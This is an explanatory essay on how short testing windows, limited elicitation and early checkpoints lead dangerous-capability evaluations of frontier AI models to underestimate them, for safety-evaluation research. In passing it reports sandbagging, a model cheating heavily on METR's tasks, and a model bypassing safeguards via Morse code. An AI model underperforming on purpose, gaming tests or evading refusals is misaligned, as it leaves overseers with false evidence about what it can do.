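# Short testing windows and early checkpoints as shared causes of underestimated AI capability

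## What tests for dangerous capabilities must show before release

Dangerous-capability testing measures how much a new AI model could help a person cause severe harm, or how much harm it could cause by acting alone, before the developer releases it. Developers and outside evaluators run these tests mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. They test one hazard domain at a time, meaning an area of possible severe harm with its own set of tests. The usual domains are biological weapons, cyberattack and autonomous AI research. If the model scores low enough in all of them, the developer can argue that it is safe to release because it lacks dangerous capabilities.

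Biologists and security specialists design tests that look very different, but evaluators often run them under the same two conditions. The testing window, which is the time between the evaluators' first access to the model and the date their results are due, is short. The evaluators also often work on an earlier version of the model than the one customers will get. Each condition can make a model look weaker than it is in every domain at once. How much that matters depends on what developers do with the scores.

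### From thresholds to an inability argument

A test score can't inform a release decision until someone sets a capability threshold, the level that counts as dangerous. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) places it where access to a model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers. For biological and chemical weapons, the middle tier starts where a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what tools available in 2021 could give. For cyber, it covers models that let small organisations automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

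Crossing a threshold is expensive. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a model at the "Critical" level needs safeguards even while it is still in development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. (This version dates from 2025. OpenAI was preparing another in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).)

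A developer's response to a capability test depends on its thresholds as well as on the model's score. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares two models from April 2026 that illustrate this. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a cyberattack exercise known as TLO in two attempts out of ten. OpenAI classified the model as High, added safeguards, opened a "Trusted Access" programme and published the results in a system card, the technical report that accompanies a release. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the same exercise in six attempts out of ten in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, but this triggered no protocol under Anthropic's scaling policy because Anthropic had no cyber threshold.

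Ideally, a safety case sets out the reasoning that connects test scores to a release decision. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates the idea's formal introduction to the UK nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as an argument, laid out claim by claim and backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the particular setting in which people will use it. The burden of proof lies with the developer, because the system is assumed to be unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. The developer must also explain why the risk is low, and showing that it ran the best available tests is not enough. In the paper's illustrative sketch, the objective is a probability below one in ten million per year that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths.

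For a model of modest abilities the simplest safety case is an inability argument, which holds that the model is safe to release because it lacks the capabilities needed to cause severe harm, even if someone tries to use it that way. Suppose a developer wants to make this argument for an invented model, M. "M lacks dangerous capabilities" is too vague to test, so the developer splits it into one subclaim per hazard domain:

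- Biology: M cannot give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological weapon.
- Cyber: M cannot automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target.
- Autonomous AI research: M cannot carry out AI research well enough to drive the development of more capable models without people.

Each subclaim needs its own evidence, and most of that evidence is indirect. Testers can't ethically find out whether an amateur could build a bioweapon with M's help, so they use proxy tasks, such as an exam on pathogen synthesis, a simulated network to break into, or a trial in which novices attempt a harmless laboratory procedure with and without the model. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), by the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, sets out the full argument for cyber capabilities. It starts with the ways harm could occur, derives proxy tasks from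 them, specifies the settings in which the model attempts the tasks, and only then brings in the results.

The argument for M holds only if all three subclaims hold, so a single false clearance makes it fail. A false clearance is a finding that a model is below a danger threshold when the model is actually above it.

Developers have rarely spelled all this out. Google DeepMind did publish an inability safety case for scheming (an AI covertly working against its developers) and cited it in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the outside reviewers could not tell whether it had played a part in the deployment decision or was a research exercise. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still called safety cases an "aspirational north star". By November, OpenAI's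 *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed them among the company's new processes and described a safety review that a model must pass at each stage from research to public release. Even without a written safety case, a developer relies on an inability argument when it releases a model without special safeguards because the model scored below every threshold.

### What evaluators do to a model, and which model they get

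Models do not show everything they can do at the first request, and getting them to show their full capability is called elicitation. Besides changing the wording of the prompt, the three main methods are scaffolding, sampling and fine-tuning. Scaffolding means building software around the model, called a scaffold, that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Sampling means letting the model make more attempts at a task, or giving it a larger token budget, which is the amount of text it may read and write in one attempt. Fine-tuning means training the model further on the kind of task being tested.

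Better elicitation can greatly raise a model's score. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of software vulnerabilities, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. Naptime researchers then gave the same model a better scaffold, and its score rose to 71% with a single attempt per problem and to 100% with several. Only the elicitation had changed. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and newer ones may depend less on their scaffolds.

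Elicitation removes spurious failures, which are failed attempts with easily fixed causes, such as a badly formatted tool call. Testers who have no time to read the failed attempts will count them as inability. Refusals also lower scores, because a model with safety training may decline a question about pathogens that it could answer. Testers therefore prefer a helpful-only model, a version not trained to refuse harmful requests, since a determined attacker may find a way around the refusals.

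Test results also depend on which version of the model the evaluators receive. Developers first train a model to predict text, which is the largest training run, and then use post-training to teach it to follow instructions, reason and use tools. They save versions of the model along the way, known as checkpoints, and a test that has to finish before the release date may have to start on one of these while post-training continues. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a survey of practice among the large developers, recommends testing a model identical or very close to the released one. Some developers are exploring whether they can instead test a nearby checkpoint in depth and then use automated measurements to confirm that later changes stay within bounds, but the Forum judges these techniques "not yet reliable".

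A test can miss capability in two ways. An elicitation shortfall is capability that evaluators miss because they did too little elicitation. A checkpoint shortfall is capability that the released model has but the tested checkpoint lacked. Perfect elicitation would remove only the elicitation shortfall.

### Why a low score proves less than a high one

Breaking into a simulated network shows that a model can break into that network, unless the answers leaked or the scoring script was broken. Failure has several possible explanations. The model may lack the skill, or it may have had a poor scaffold, run out of tokens, or needed a fifth attempt when it got four. It may even have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging and have observed in experiments, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

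A score is therefore a lower bound on capability, and an inability argument needs an upper bound. Write *m* for the measured score, *c* for the released model's true capability on the same scale, and *T* for the danger threshold. Testing supports the statement that *c* is at least *m*. The developer needs *c* to be below *T*, and *m* being below *T* does not deliver that. What would deliver it is a further premise about the shortfall:

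*c* − *m* < *T* − *m*

If a model scores 40 and the threshold is 60, clearing it for release is sound only if the test underestimated its capability by less than 20 points. Evaluators can't tell from the score alone how much the test missed.

(The proxy tasks bring in a different error, which can run either way. A capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model hunts for a hidden string in a prepared system, may be easier than a real attack, and then a high score overstates the danger. The bound concerns what the model can do on the tasks in the test.)

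In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that current methods cannot establish upper bounds on a model's capabilities, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out everything it can do. More training, a new scaffold or a new way of prompting may turn any failure into a success. They add that a model which narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task might learn the missing pieces from material in its prompt while working on the task. Their companion paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), treats adequate elicitation as one of several hidden assumptions in safety plans. It proposes that regulators make developers state and defend each assumption, and halt development where the defence is inadequate.

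Barnett and Thiergart's objection is hard to dispute logically, but an inability argument about misuse can rest on a weaker claim. What M could do for a perfect elicitor doesn't matter if no such person exists. The developer needs a ceiling on what actual attackers could get out of M, and evaluators have advantages over attackers, including helpful-only versions and permission to fine-tune. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle but doubt that it describes current tests. They also note that the advantage vanishes if someone steals the model's weights, the numerical values that make up the trained model. Their objection still applies in full to a model acting on its own, because there is no attacker to measure against.

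Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* defines sufficient elicitation by the score a model would reach with an amount of enhancement "comparable to what a motivated bad actor would carry out". This gives testers a target, but an imprecise one. Barnett and Thiergart require evaluators to outdo attackers, whereas DeepMind asks them only to match attackers' effort and considers doing more probably too conservative. Matching that effort seems insufficient, because attackers can keep working for months after release and use techniques the public discovers in the meantime. DeepMind's researchers concede that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance, and that how much elicitation a test needs is "an open question".

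Other frameworks are no more exact. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives a score of 75% to one developer's promise to match its elicitation to the resources of the relevant attackers, but asks for details of those resources and of the computing power used for fine-tuning. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judges that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. Its example is a system that was found, only after its release, to give bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code.

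OpenAI's rules reflect this asymmetry, at least on paper. They treat a one-time elicitation as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling", and OpenAI keeps a safety margin between the measured score and the danger threshold to allow for capability the test missed. It also says it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were. In a similar case in 2026, OpenAI first announced that its model Astra might reach the Critical level in cyber. It then ran more evaluations and concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model did reach that level.

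### Random error and bias

A score can be wrong at random or consistently in one direction, and the two errors call for different remedies. Suppose a family weighs four suitcases on a bathroom scale before a flight with a limit of 23 kilograms. If the readings vary by up to a kilogram in either direction, the average of several weighings will be close to the truth. But if the scale always reads two kilograms light, weighing again won't help, because a 24-kilogram suitcase will show 22 every time and seem to be within the limit. Comparing it with the other three suitcases won't reveal the error either, because they were weighed on the same scale.

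Capability tests have a lot of random error. GPT-5.5's two completions in ten attempts are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. A few hundred more attempts would narrow that range considerably, but they wouldn't correct for a faulty scaffold or a token budget that runs out halfway through the attack, because those faults lower the chance of success on every attempt. They bias the result downward, so more attempts under the same conditions only make testers more confident in a number that is too low.

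A shared bias is an error in which one cause pushes the results of several tests in the same direction. Too little testing time, or too early a checkpoint, can lower the scores for biology, cyber and AI research together. A reviewer who sees three low scores from three separate teams may well take their agreement as confirmation. Random errors would tend to make some scores too high and others too low, and that scatter would give the reviewer a reason to be careful.

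## How a short testing window limits every domain at once

Before biologists or security specialists can learn anything about a new model, somebody has to get it running properly in their tests. Most of this setup is the same across domains, and it takes up the first days of the window, so every domain has only the remaining days to get results.

### From first access to deadline

Before testing can start, outside evaluators need accounts, an agreement on terms, and the right versions of the model. They normally reach an unreleased model through an API, which lets their programs send requests to the model on the developer's servers. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI agents complete long tasks, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, its name for a helpful-only model. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought,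 the reasoning it writes before answering.

If testers have only a version of a model that refuses, its refusals can spoil a whole set of tests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests the biological capabilities of models, examined GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with OpenAI's content filters switched off, but the model itself could still refuse. The model wholly or partly refused 23% of its attempts at a task about evading DNA-order screening, and it refused so much of a protein-design exercise that SecureBio could conclude little from the rest. Two months later, SecureBio had a railfree version of the next model. According to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, that version set a new high score on the screening task, while the version OpenAI meant to launch refused to attempt it.

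Next, the evaluators have to learn how the model calls tools. A scaffold requires tool requests to be in a particular format. If the developer trained the new model on a different format, requests fail for reasons unrelated to biology or hacking. Evaluators find and fix these failures by running a few easy tasks, reading what went wrong and repairing the scaffold until the tasks succeed. A developer can shorten this process. For example, OpenAI gave METR a setup guide for its own scaffold, the Codex harness, and gave SecureBio suggestions for drawing out the model's full capability.

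Testers then have many tests to run. SecureBio put all 322 questions of its virology test to GPT-5.5 at least ten times, which makes more than 3,000 answers for one of its four knowledge tests. Agentic tasks, in which the model works through many steps with tools, take longer per attempt. METR's suite contains over 100 tasks that would take a person anything from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

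The transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the model did, come last. SecureBio's reviewers noticed that GPT-5.5 reasoned well about biology but sometimes made simple mistakes with its tools, such as submitting a Python script with bad indentation. That looks like a spurious failure. To learn what the model would have scored without it, testers have to change the submission tool or allow a second try, and then rerun the tasks. Three of SecureBio's biologists also spent a total of about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the model, which is possible only if the right specialists are free that week.

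### What evaluators drop first

Testers can do all the work up to a working scaffold once for every domain. They then have to run the tests, read the transcripts and re-run the failures separately for each domain, because this takes expertise in that domain. A virologist, for example, can't tell from a transcript why an attack on a simulated network stalled.

Evaluators can't skip the set-up, since without it they get no scores at all. So when time is short they cut the work that comes after the first results, along with anything optional. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, list what usually goes when outside evaluators have three weeks or less: designing new tests, adapting old ones, building a scaffold for the particular model, and re-running failed tests. What survives is basic prompting and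 public benchmarks, which are often enough to find only the obvious problems. (Their list rests on published evaluation reports, earlier literature and conversations with experts. It doesn't come from an experiment that gave matched teams different amounts of time, which would be much better evidence.)

SecureBio's assessment of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a recent example of a short testing window. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes SecureBio's disclosure that OpenAI agreed to five business days, that SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment, and that it then received only four days. SecureBio's earlier assessment of GPT-5.5 did not systematically try to get around the model's refusals, although that may have been a choice of scope rather than a result of limited time.

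When time is short, the steps testers cut first are mostly the ones that remove spurious failures. These omissions are hard to see afterwards because a rushed campaign still produces a score for every domain it covers. To detect them, a reader would need to know how many failed attempts the testers read, and reports don't always include that number.

A short testing window can also raise a score. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tasks more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold, and that the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the cheating. Testers who have no time to read transcripts will miss some cheating and count it as success. Charnock and colleagues expect longer windows to reduce false alarms as well as missed capabilities. When a script checks the final result and the model can tamper with the check, rushed testing can make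 the score too high or too low, and nobody knows in advance which error will be larger.

### An illustrative example of set-up cost

The following numbers are invented. One team has to test a new model in five domains, one after another. Set-up takes four working days and serves all five. With a window of *W* days, set-up of *S* days and *n* domains, each domain gets:

(*W* − *S*) / *n*

A window of 10 working days leaves (10 − 4) / 5 = 1.2 days per domain, and a window of 20 leaves 3.2. Doubling the window therefore multiplies the time per domain by about 2.7, because set-up happens only once. If the developer delivers the model two days late and keeps the deadline, a 10-day window shrinks to 8 days and each domain loses a third of its time.

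The formula leaves no time for any domain in a four-day window, yet SecureBio assessed Astra in four days. The example's assumptions don't hold for SecureBio, which specialises in biology and so doesn't have to divide its window among five domains. It also brought tests it had already run on earlier OpenAI models.

Scaffolds carried over from earlier models make the biggest difference. If the new model calls tools the same way as its predecessor, set-up might take one day instead of four. The 10-day window then leaves 1.8 days per domain and the 20-day window 3.8, so doubling the window only slightly more than doubles the testing time. But a scaffold tuned to the old model may suit the new one badly and still run without errors, which gives evaluators little reason to check it.

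If five separate teams work in parallel after the common set-up, the domains no longer compete for the same people, and each team has six days in the short window instead of 1.2, and 16 in the long one. But the developer's release date still ends all five campaigns on the same day, and a fault in the common set-up still affects all five. A team that needs ten days to read its transcripts and re-run the failures won't finish in the short window, whether it is testing for biology or cyber.

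More staff can partly make up for a short testing window, since ten people read transcripts faster than two. But they can't re-run failures until the first runs have finished, and hiring doesn't help when the model itself is the bottleneck.

### One endpoint and a limited budget

In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that researchers often share a single endpoint (an address to which their programs send requests) and its usage cap with other testers. They hit the cap quickly and can't run large or thorough tests before deployment.

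As another invented example, suppose the cap is one million tokens per minute, or 1.44 billion per day. If one long agentic attempt uses ten million tokens, the endpoint can handle 144 attempts a day. A suite of 100 tasks with ten attempts each needs 1,000 attempts, which would take one team about seven days of continuous running, even with the endpoint to itself. Five teams with suites of that size would need about five weeks. Working in parallel would not shorten this, because they share one queue, and every re-run after a scaffold repair goes to the back of it.

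A token cap affects long tasks much more than short knowledge tests, which use far fewer tokens. Long tasks are common in tests of cyber and autonomous AI research, and they are increasingly part of biology testing.

As a partial remedy, Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers let evaluators see log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to produce each piece of text. Evaluators could then estimate the model's average performance from fewer samples. This would save queries and reduce random error, but it would not reduce the bias from a badly fitted scaffold.

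Cost also limits testing. Axios reports that the computing needed to run some cyber benchmarks is becoming prohibitively expensive. It also quotes Chris Canal of the evaluation company EquiStamp, whom a client asked to build a harder benchmark from serious, unpublished software flaws. A single such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a set of ten would cost $500,000 to $1 million before any model was tested on it. Nobody can commission and finish such a benchmark within a two-week window, so evaluators have to build difficult tests between campaigns, and a rushed campaign can use only tests that already exist.

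The developer often controls both the time and the computing budget. In a report NPR cites, METR disclosed that it does not pay for all the computing power it uses on AI companies' products, and that this gives it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with them. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that short windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks all feel "downstream" of the evaluators' dependence on the developers' goodwill. If he is right, an evaluator with little bargaining power is likely to get both few days and few queries for every domain it tests.

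### Windows on record

The Financial Times published the best-known account of shrinking testing windows in April 2025. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* summarise it. Testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023 but only days with o3, a reasoning model. People involved said the work was less thorough and short of resources, and attributed the hurry to competition with Meta, Google and xAI. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had run its specialised fine-tuning tests for misuse only on older, less capable models.

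OpenAI disputed the conclusion. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also cited the efficiency of automated testing. It said that no common standard requires steps such as fine-tuning, and that the checkpoints it tests are nearly identical to the final models.

Comparing six months of testing in 2023 with a few days overstates how much testing was lost, because software can run and grade thousands of questions overnight, and the six months presumably included building tests that later teams could reuse. But automation mostly speeds up running and grading the tests. It does less to shorten the wait for access, and it doesn't make biologists available for 22 hours. A formatting fault can also cause automated grading to record thousands of failures without anyone noticing.

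Outside evaluators have since disclosed several testing windows themselves. In *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*, METR says it got access four weeks before the release. SecureBio's policy is to disclose the testing window for each assessment and to state publicly when its access was insufficient.

| Model | Evaluator | Window | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI's testers, unnamed | six months | Financial Times, via The Decoder and City AM |
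| o3 | OpenAI's testers, unnamed | days | Financial Times, via The Decoder |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | outside evaluators | one week | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | METR | access four weeks before release | METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute | less than a week | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April 2026 | SecureBio |
| GPT-6 Astra | SecureBio | five business days agreed, four received | NPR |
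| Unnamed models, 2026 | several outside testers | in some cases "just days instead of weeks" | Axios |

The entries measure different things. The six months for GPT-4 covers the whole testing period, so each outside evaluator may have had less time. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues reported no sign that any frontier developer had given outside evaluators more than 20 business days. Twenty business days is the minimum the European Union's code of practice considers appropriate for most tests, and METR's four weeks with GPT-5 roughly matches it. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice.

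A steady decline in testing time is harder to establish than press accounts suggest. The table mixes evaluators with different tests and different relationships with the developers, and people who feel rushed have more reason to talk to journalists. The closest to a fair comparison is SecureBio, which had six weekdays for GPT-5.5 and four for Astra, but two cases can't establish a trend. The table better supports the more modest claim that several outside evaluations of leading models in 2025 and 2026 took about a week or less, well within the range where Charnock and colleagues expect testers to give up re-runs and new scaffolds.

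### The developer's own window

Developers can test for longer because they have the model throughout training and don't need to request access. OpenAI described the work before GPT-5.6 became generally available as its "most extensive evaluation period yet", and testing continued while selected customers were already using a preview. OpenAI also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of Nvidia chip, to search automatically for prompts that would get past its safeguards. That is about 29 days of continuous work for a thousand such chips. No outside evaluator in the table is known to have had comparable computing power, though the search tested safeguards rather than capabilities, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI put similar effort into elicitation.

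OpenAI evaluated Astra using public and private cyber benchmarks and expert assessments. SecureBio's four days of testing were a small addition to a longer programme. Short testing windows may therefore weaken an inability argument less than the table implies if the argument relies mainly on the developer's own scores.

How much less is unclear. Some of the complaints in the Financial Times came from inside OpenAI. According to City AM, some researchers there said the company no longer tested rigorously for biological-weapon risks. A long in-house programme may also include only a few days of testing on the version customers will get. Charnock and colleagues note that a model can change significantly during a window of 20 business days, so a developer that begins early has more time for elicitation but spends much of it on an older checkpoint.

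Comparing outside evaluators' results with the developer's would help. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI once gave METR a formal assurance that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This kind of assurance gives outside evaluators some evidence that their short window didn't miss something the developer had already found. But if both sides used the same poorly fitted scaffold, their results would agree even if both underestimated the model's capability.

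## Scaffolding: what more days of work on the agent add

The scaffold for an agentic test can be a short program. When METR tested GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, its scaffold sent the model the task and a record of everything done so far, picked the next action out of the reply, ran it, added the result to the record and repeated these steps. If the record grew too long, the scaffold cut out the middle.

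Even a simple agent program produces spurious failures. GPT-4o sometimes put so much blank space in a tool call that it broke the run. A few lines of error handling would fix this once somebody had read the transcript. Extra days of testing mostly allow more rounds of reading transcripts and fixing such problems.

### How evaluators improve a scaffold

METR's guidelines for elicitation divide the tasks into a practice set and a held-out set, and the work then goes in this order:

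1. Run the model on the practice tasks with a basic scaffold. It needs at least a command line, room for the model to reason, and some way of handling tasks too long for the model to read at once.
2. Read the failed runs and identify the main causes.
3. Repair the most important causes by changing the prompt, the tools or the code, or by training the model further, and run the practice tasks again.
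4. Stop when no easily fixed fault is left and every major type of failure has had some attention. Evaluators may also stop after dealing with the five biggest causes if new ones keep appearing.
5. Run the held-out tasks, and classify each failure before scoring it.

Evaluators hold some tasks back because a scaffold can overfit to the tasks they use to develop it. For example, a hint that helps the agent solve one practice puzzle raises the practice score without helping it solve others. A practice score far above the held-out score is a sign of overfitting, while failures on even the easy tasks suggest that the scaffold still needs work.

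The scoring depends on three classes of failure:

| Class | Example | Scoring on the held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A bug in the scaffold cuts off part of the task instructions | Fix the fault and re-run, patch the run and continue from there, or count it as a success |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Count it as a failure, after a serious attempt to cure this type of failure on the practice tasks |
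| Trade-off | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Either treat it as spurious, or fix the main causes on the practice tasks and count whatever remains as failure |

When an agent faces a trade-off, a simple change that helps on one kind of task may hurt on another. Telling the agent to hurry would help in the table's example, but it would hurt on tasks where careful checking improves the result.

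Sorting real failures from spurious ones takes judgement. METR treats a model's habit as spurious if an attentive person with no expertise in the subject can spot the mistake and it keeps recurring in the same direction. So evaluators don't need a virologist to find most spurious failures, though they may need one to decide whether a remaining failure is real. METR calls its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and says it has not confirmed by experiment that the classes of failure behave as it expects. A developer could also label inconvenient failures "real". To guard against this, METR recommends a written explanation of every failed run, which an outside reviewer can check against the transcript.

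Few short testing campaigns have time to read every transcript. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 transcripts, many over 10,000 words long, from nine models that each attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks ten times. At 10,000 words per transcript and a reading speed of 15,000 words an hour, one person would need about 470 hours, or twelve working weeks, to read the 710 transcripts from one model. Evaluators instead read a sample or have another model search for known faults.

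The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a similar checklist for its own staff, *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. It includes a baseline, a pilot study, a search for egregious failures and precautions against leaking test answers into the practice work. Researchers also report what did not work, so that colleagues don't repeat it. AISI does elicitation research in cyber, autonomous systems and criminal misuse, and it describes current methods as often "poorly transferable across models and tasks". If so, researchers have to redo some of the scaffold work for each new model.

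### METR's tests of o1-preview and o1

The best-documented case of a hurried scaffold is METR's 2024 test of o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model. According to the September 2024 edition of OpenAI's *o1 system card*, METR received an early version on 26 August and o1-preview itself on 3 September, and ended its evaluation on 9 September. It therefore had o1-preview for five weekdays.

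With METR's basic scaffold, o1-preview scored below public models. It used tools badly and responded poorly to feedback from the environment, although it seemed better than public models at making sensible plans and writing code in one go. METR then adapted the scaffold to those strengths by generating several options at each step, selecting among them, and using o1-preview to advise other models. The resulting agent performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model, did on the basic scaffold.

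Some of that gain may come from the models receiving the advice, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not get its own scaffold for the comparison. But the changes had smaller and mixed effects on other models, so METR had removed a mismatch between this model and the old scaffold, not simply found a scaffold that was better for every model.

METR judged that only a small proportion of the remaining failures reflected fundamental limitations, so most still looked fixable. It reported that neither o1-preview nor the smaller o1-mini exceeded the best public model, but also that it could not confidently put an upper bound on their capabilities. A reader who saw only the first of these findings could have used it to support an inability argument.

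METR got a similar result when it tested an earlier checkpoint of the full o1 model than the one released. OpenAI (2024) reports that o1 seemed to do worse than a public model on the simple scaffold. On a tailored scaffold that chose among six options at each step, o1 beat the best public model's result on the simple scaffold and performed about as well as people who had two hours per task. METR estimated that about 70% of the remaining failures it observed were likely spurious, including failures to use the supplied tools correctly. METR also had no information about the tool-use formats on which OpenAI had trained the model, which it gave as one reason not to treat the result as a good upper bound.

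### What spurious failures could add to a score

An estimate that 70% of failures are spurious does not mean that 70% of failed runs would have succeeded. An agent may get past a badly formatted command and then fail because it doesn't understand the problem. The corrected score depends on how many repaired runs go on to succeed. Write *s* for the measured success rate, *f* for the spurious share of failures, and *r* for the share of repaired runs that succeed:

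corrected score = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *f* × *r*

Suppose an agent succeeds in 30% of its runs (an invented figure) and 70% of its failures are spurious, as METR estimated for o1. Spurious failures then make up 49% of all runs. If every repaired run succeeds, the score rises from 30% to 79%. If half of them succeed, it rises to 54.5%. With a danger threshold of 60%, the developer could clear the model at 54.5% but not at 79%. The score reaches the threshold if about 61% of the repaired runs succeed.

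METR has one small measurement of *r*, from its test of GPT-4o. Its annotators picked out the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs, and METR classed 78 of the mistakes as spurious (51%), 68 as real (45%) and six as trade-offs (4%). METR then took ten failed runs in which the model had suddenly jumped to an unsupported conclusion, rewound each to that point, sampled new actions until one was free of the mistake, and let the agent continue. Four of the ten runs succeeded. Half of the other six got stuck repeating the same action until their tokens ran out, a problem that might also be fixable.

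A rate of four out of ten would put the corrected score in the example at about 50%. But with only ten runs, the true rate could be between roughly 12% and 74%, which would put the corrected score between 36% and 66%. METR also chose runs from tasks where it expected spurious failures, and it patched only one type of mistake. Evaluators could not safely use evidence like this to conclude that a model falls below a 60% threshold. They have to make the repairs and rerun the tasks to get a usable number.

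More days of work on the agent help less and less, though. METR sorted GPT-4o's mistakes into seventeen types, and the five most common types accounted for about 74% of the mistakes. The two largest were bad reasoning and bad plans, which are hard to repair with a better tool. Submitting an answer too early accounted for 12%. After the first few repairs, evaluators are left with many less common types of mistake, and fixing each one rescues only a few runs.

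Evaluators differ widely in how much work they put into eliciting a model's capabilities. When METR tested six DeepSeek and Qwen models in 2025, it ran each model 1,048 times but spent only about one workday on elicitation for each. It used the same scaffold for all six with slight modifications, and listed limited elicitation first among the study's limitations. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports that METR spent much longer, two to three engineer-weeks, tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its main research on task length. METR found DeepSeek's mid-2025 models about level with the leading models of late 2024. The difference in scaffold work could explain some of that lag, and METR says other scaffolds might have drawn out much more capability.

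### Do newer models gain less?

The o1 tests are two years old, and developers now train models extensively to use tools, so a plain agent loop may bring out most of what a new model can do. The older evidence is also mixed. METR's experiment on versions of GPT-4 found that scaffolding added only 8 percentage points, a gain that was not statistically significant.

Software engineering gives some support to the idea that the gains from scaffolding have shrunk. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, collects scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that range from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range is only 73.2% to 77.6%. Higher scores leave less room for improvement, which explains only part of the difference. The best scaffold removed about 30% of the failures that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had with the worst one, compared with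 about 16% for the Opus models. Because the survey pools two Opus models, part of that 16% may come from the newer model rather than the scaffold.

People often asked METR whether its generic scaffolds underestimated models that are normally used in Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI built around their own models. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared the scaffolds on the length of task a model completes half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did no better in Claude Code than in ReAct, a simple loop of action and result, with Claude Code ahead in 50.7% of resamples of the data. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's Triframe, which generates several possible actions and picks the best, in only 14.5% of resamples.

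METR had to fix the scoring code to get this result. The code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, which METR discovered by reading transcripts from tasks where the commercial agents did much worse than expected. A product like Claude Code also might not do as well in this setting because its users can normally step in when it goes wrong, whereas METR's tasks run with nobody there. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, even though there was no user.

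A larger comparison from October 2026 found that the scaffold made even less difference to scores. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open-weight models on 642 coding tasks in three scaffolds. The task explained 32% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7%, and the scaffold 0.3%. The scaffold had a larger effect on token use. One model, Kimi K3, used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another, so under a shared usage cap an inefficient scaffold could still halve the number of runs evaluators can complete.

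Other measurements on recent models suggest the opposite. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro of 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. It also cites differences between scaffolds of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking on a related benchmark.

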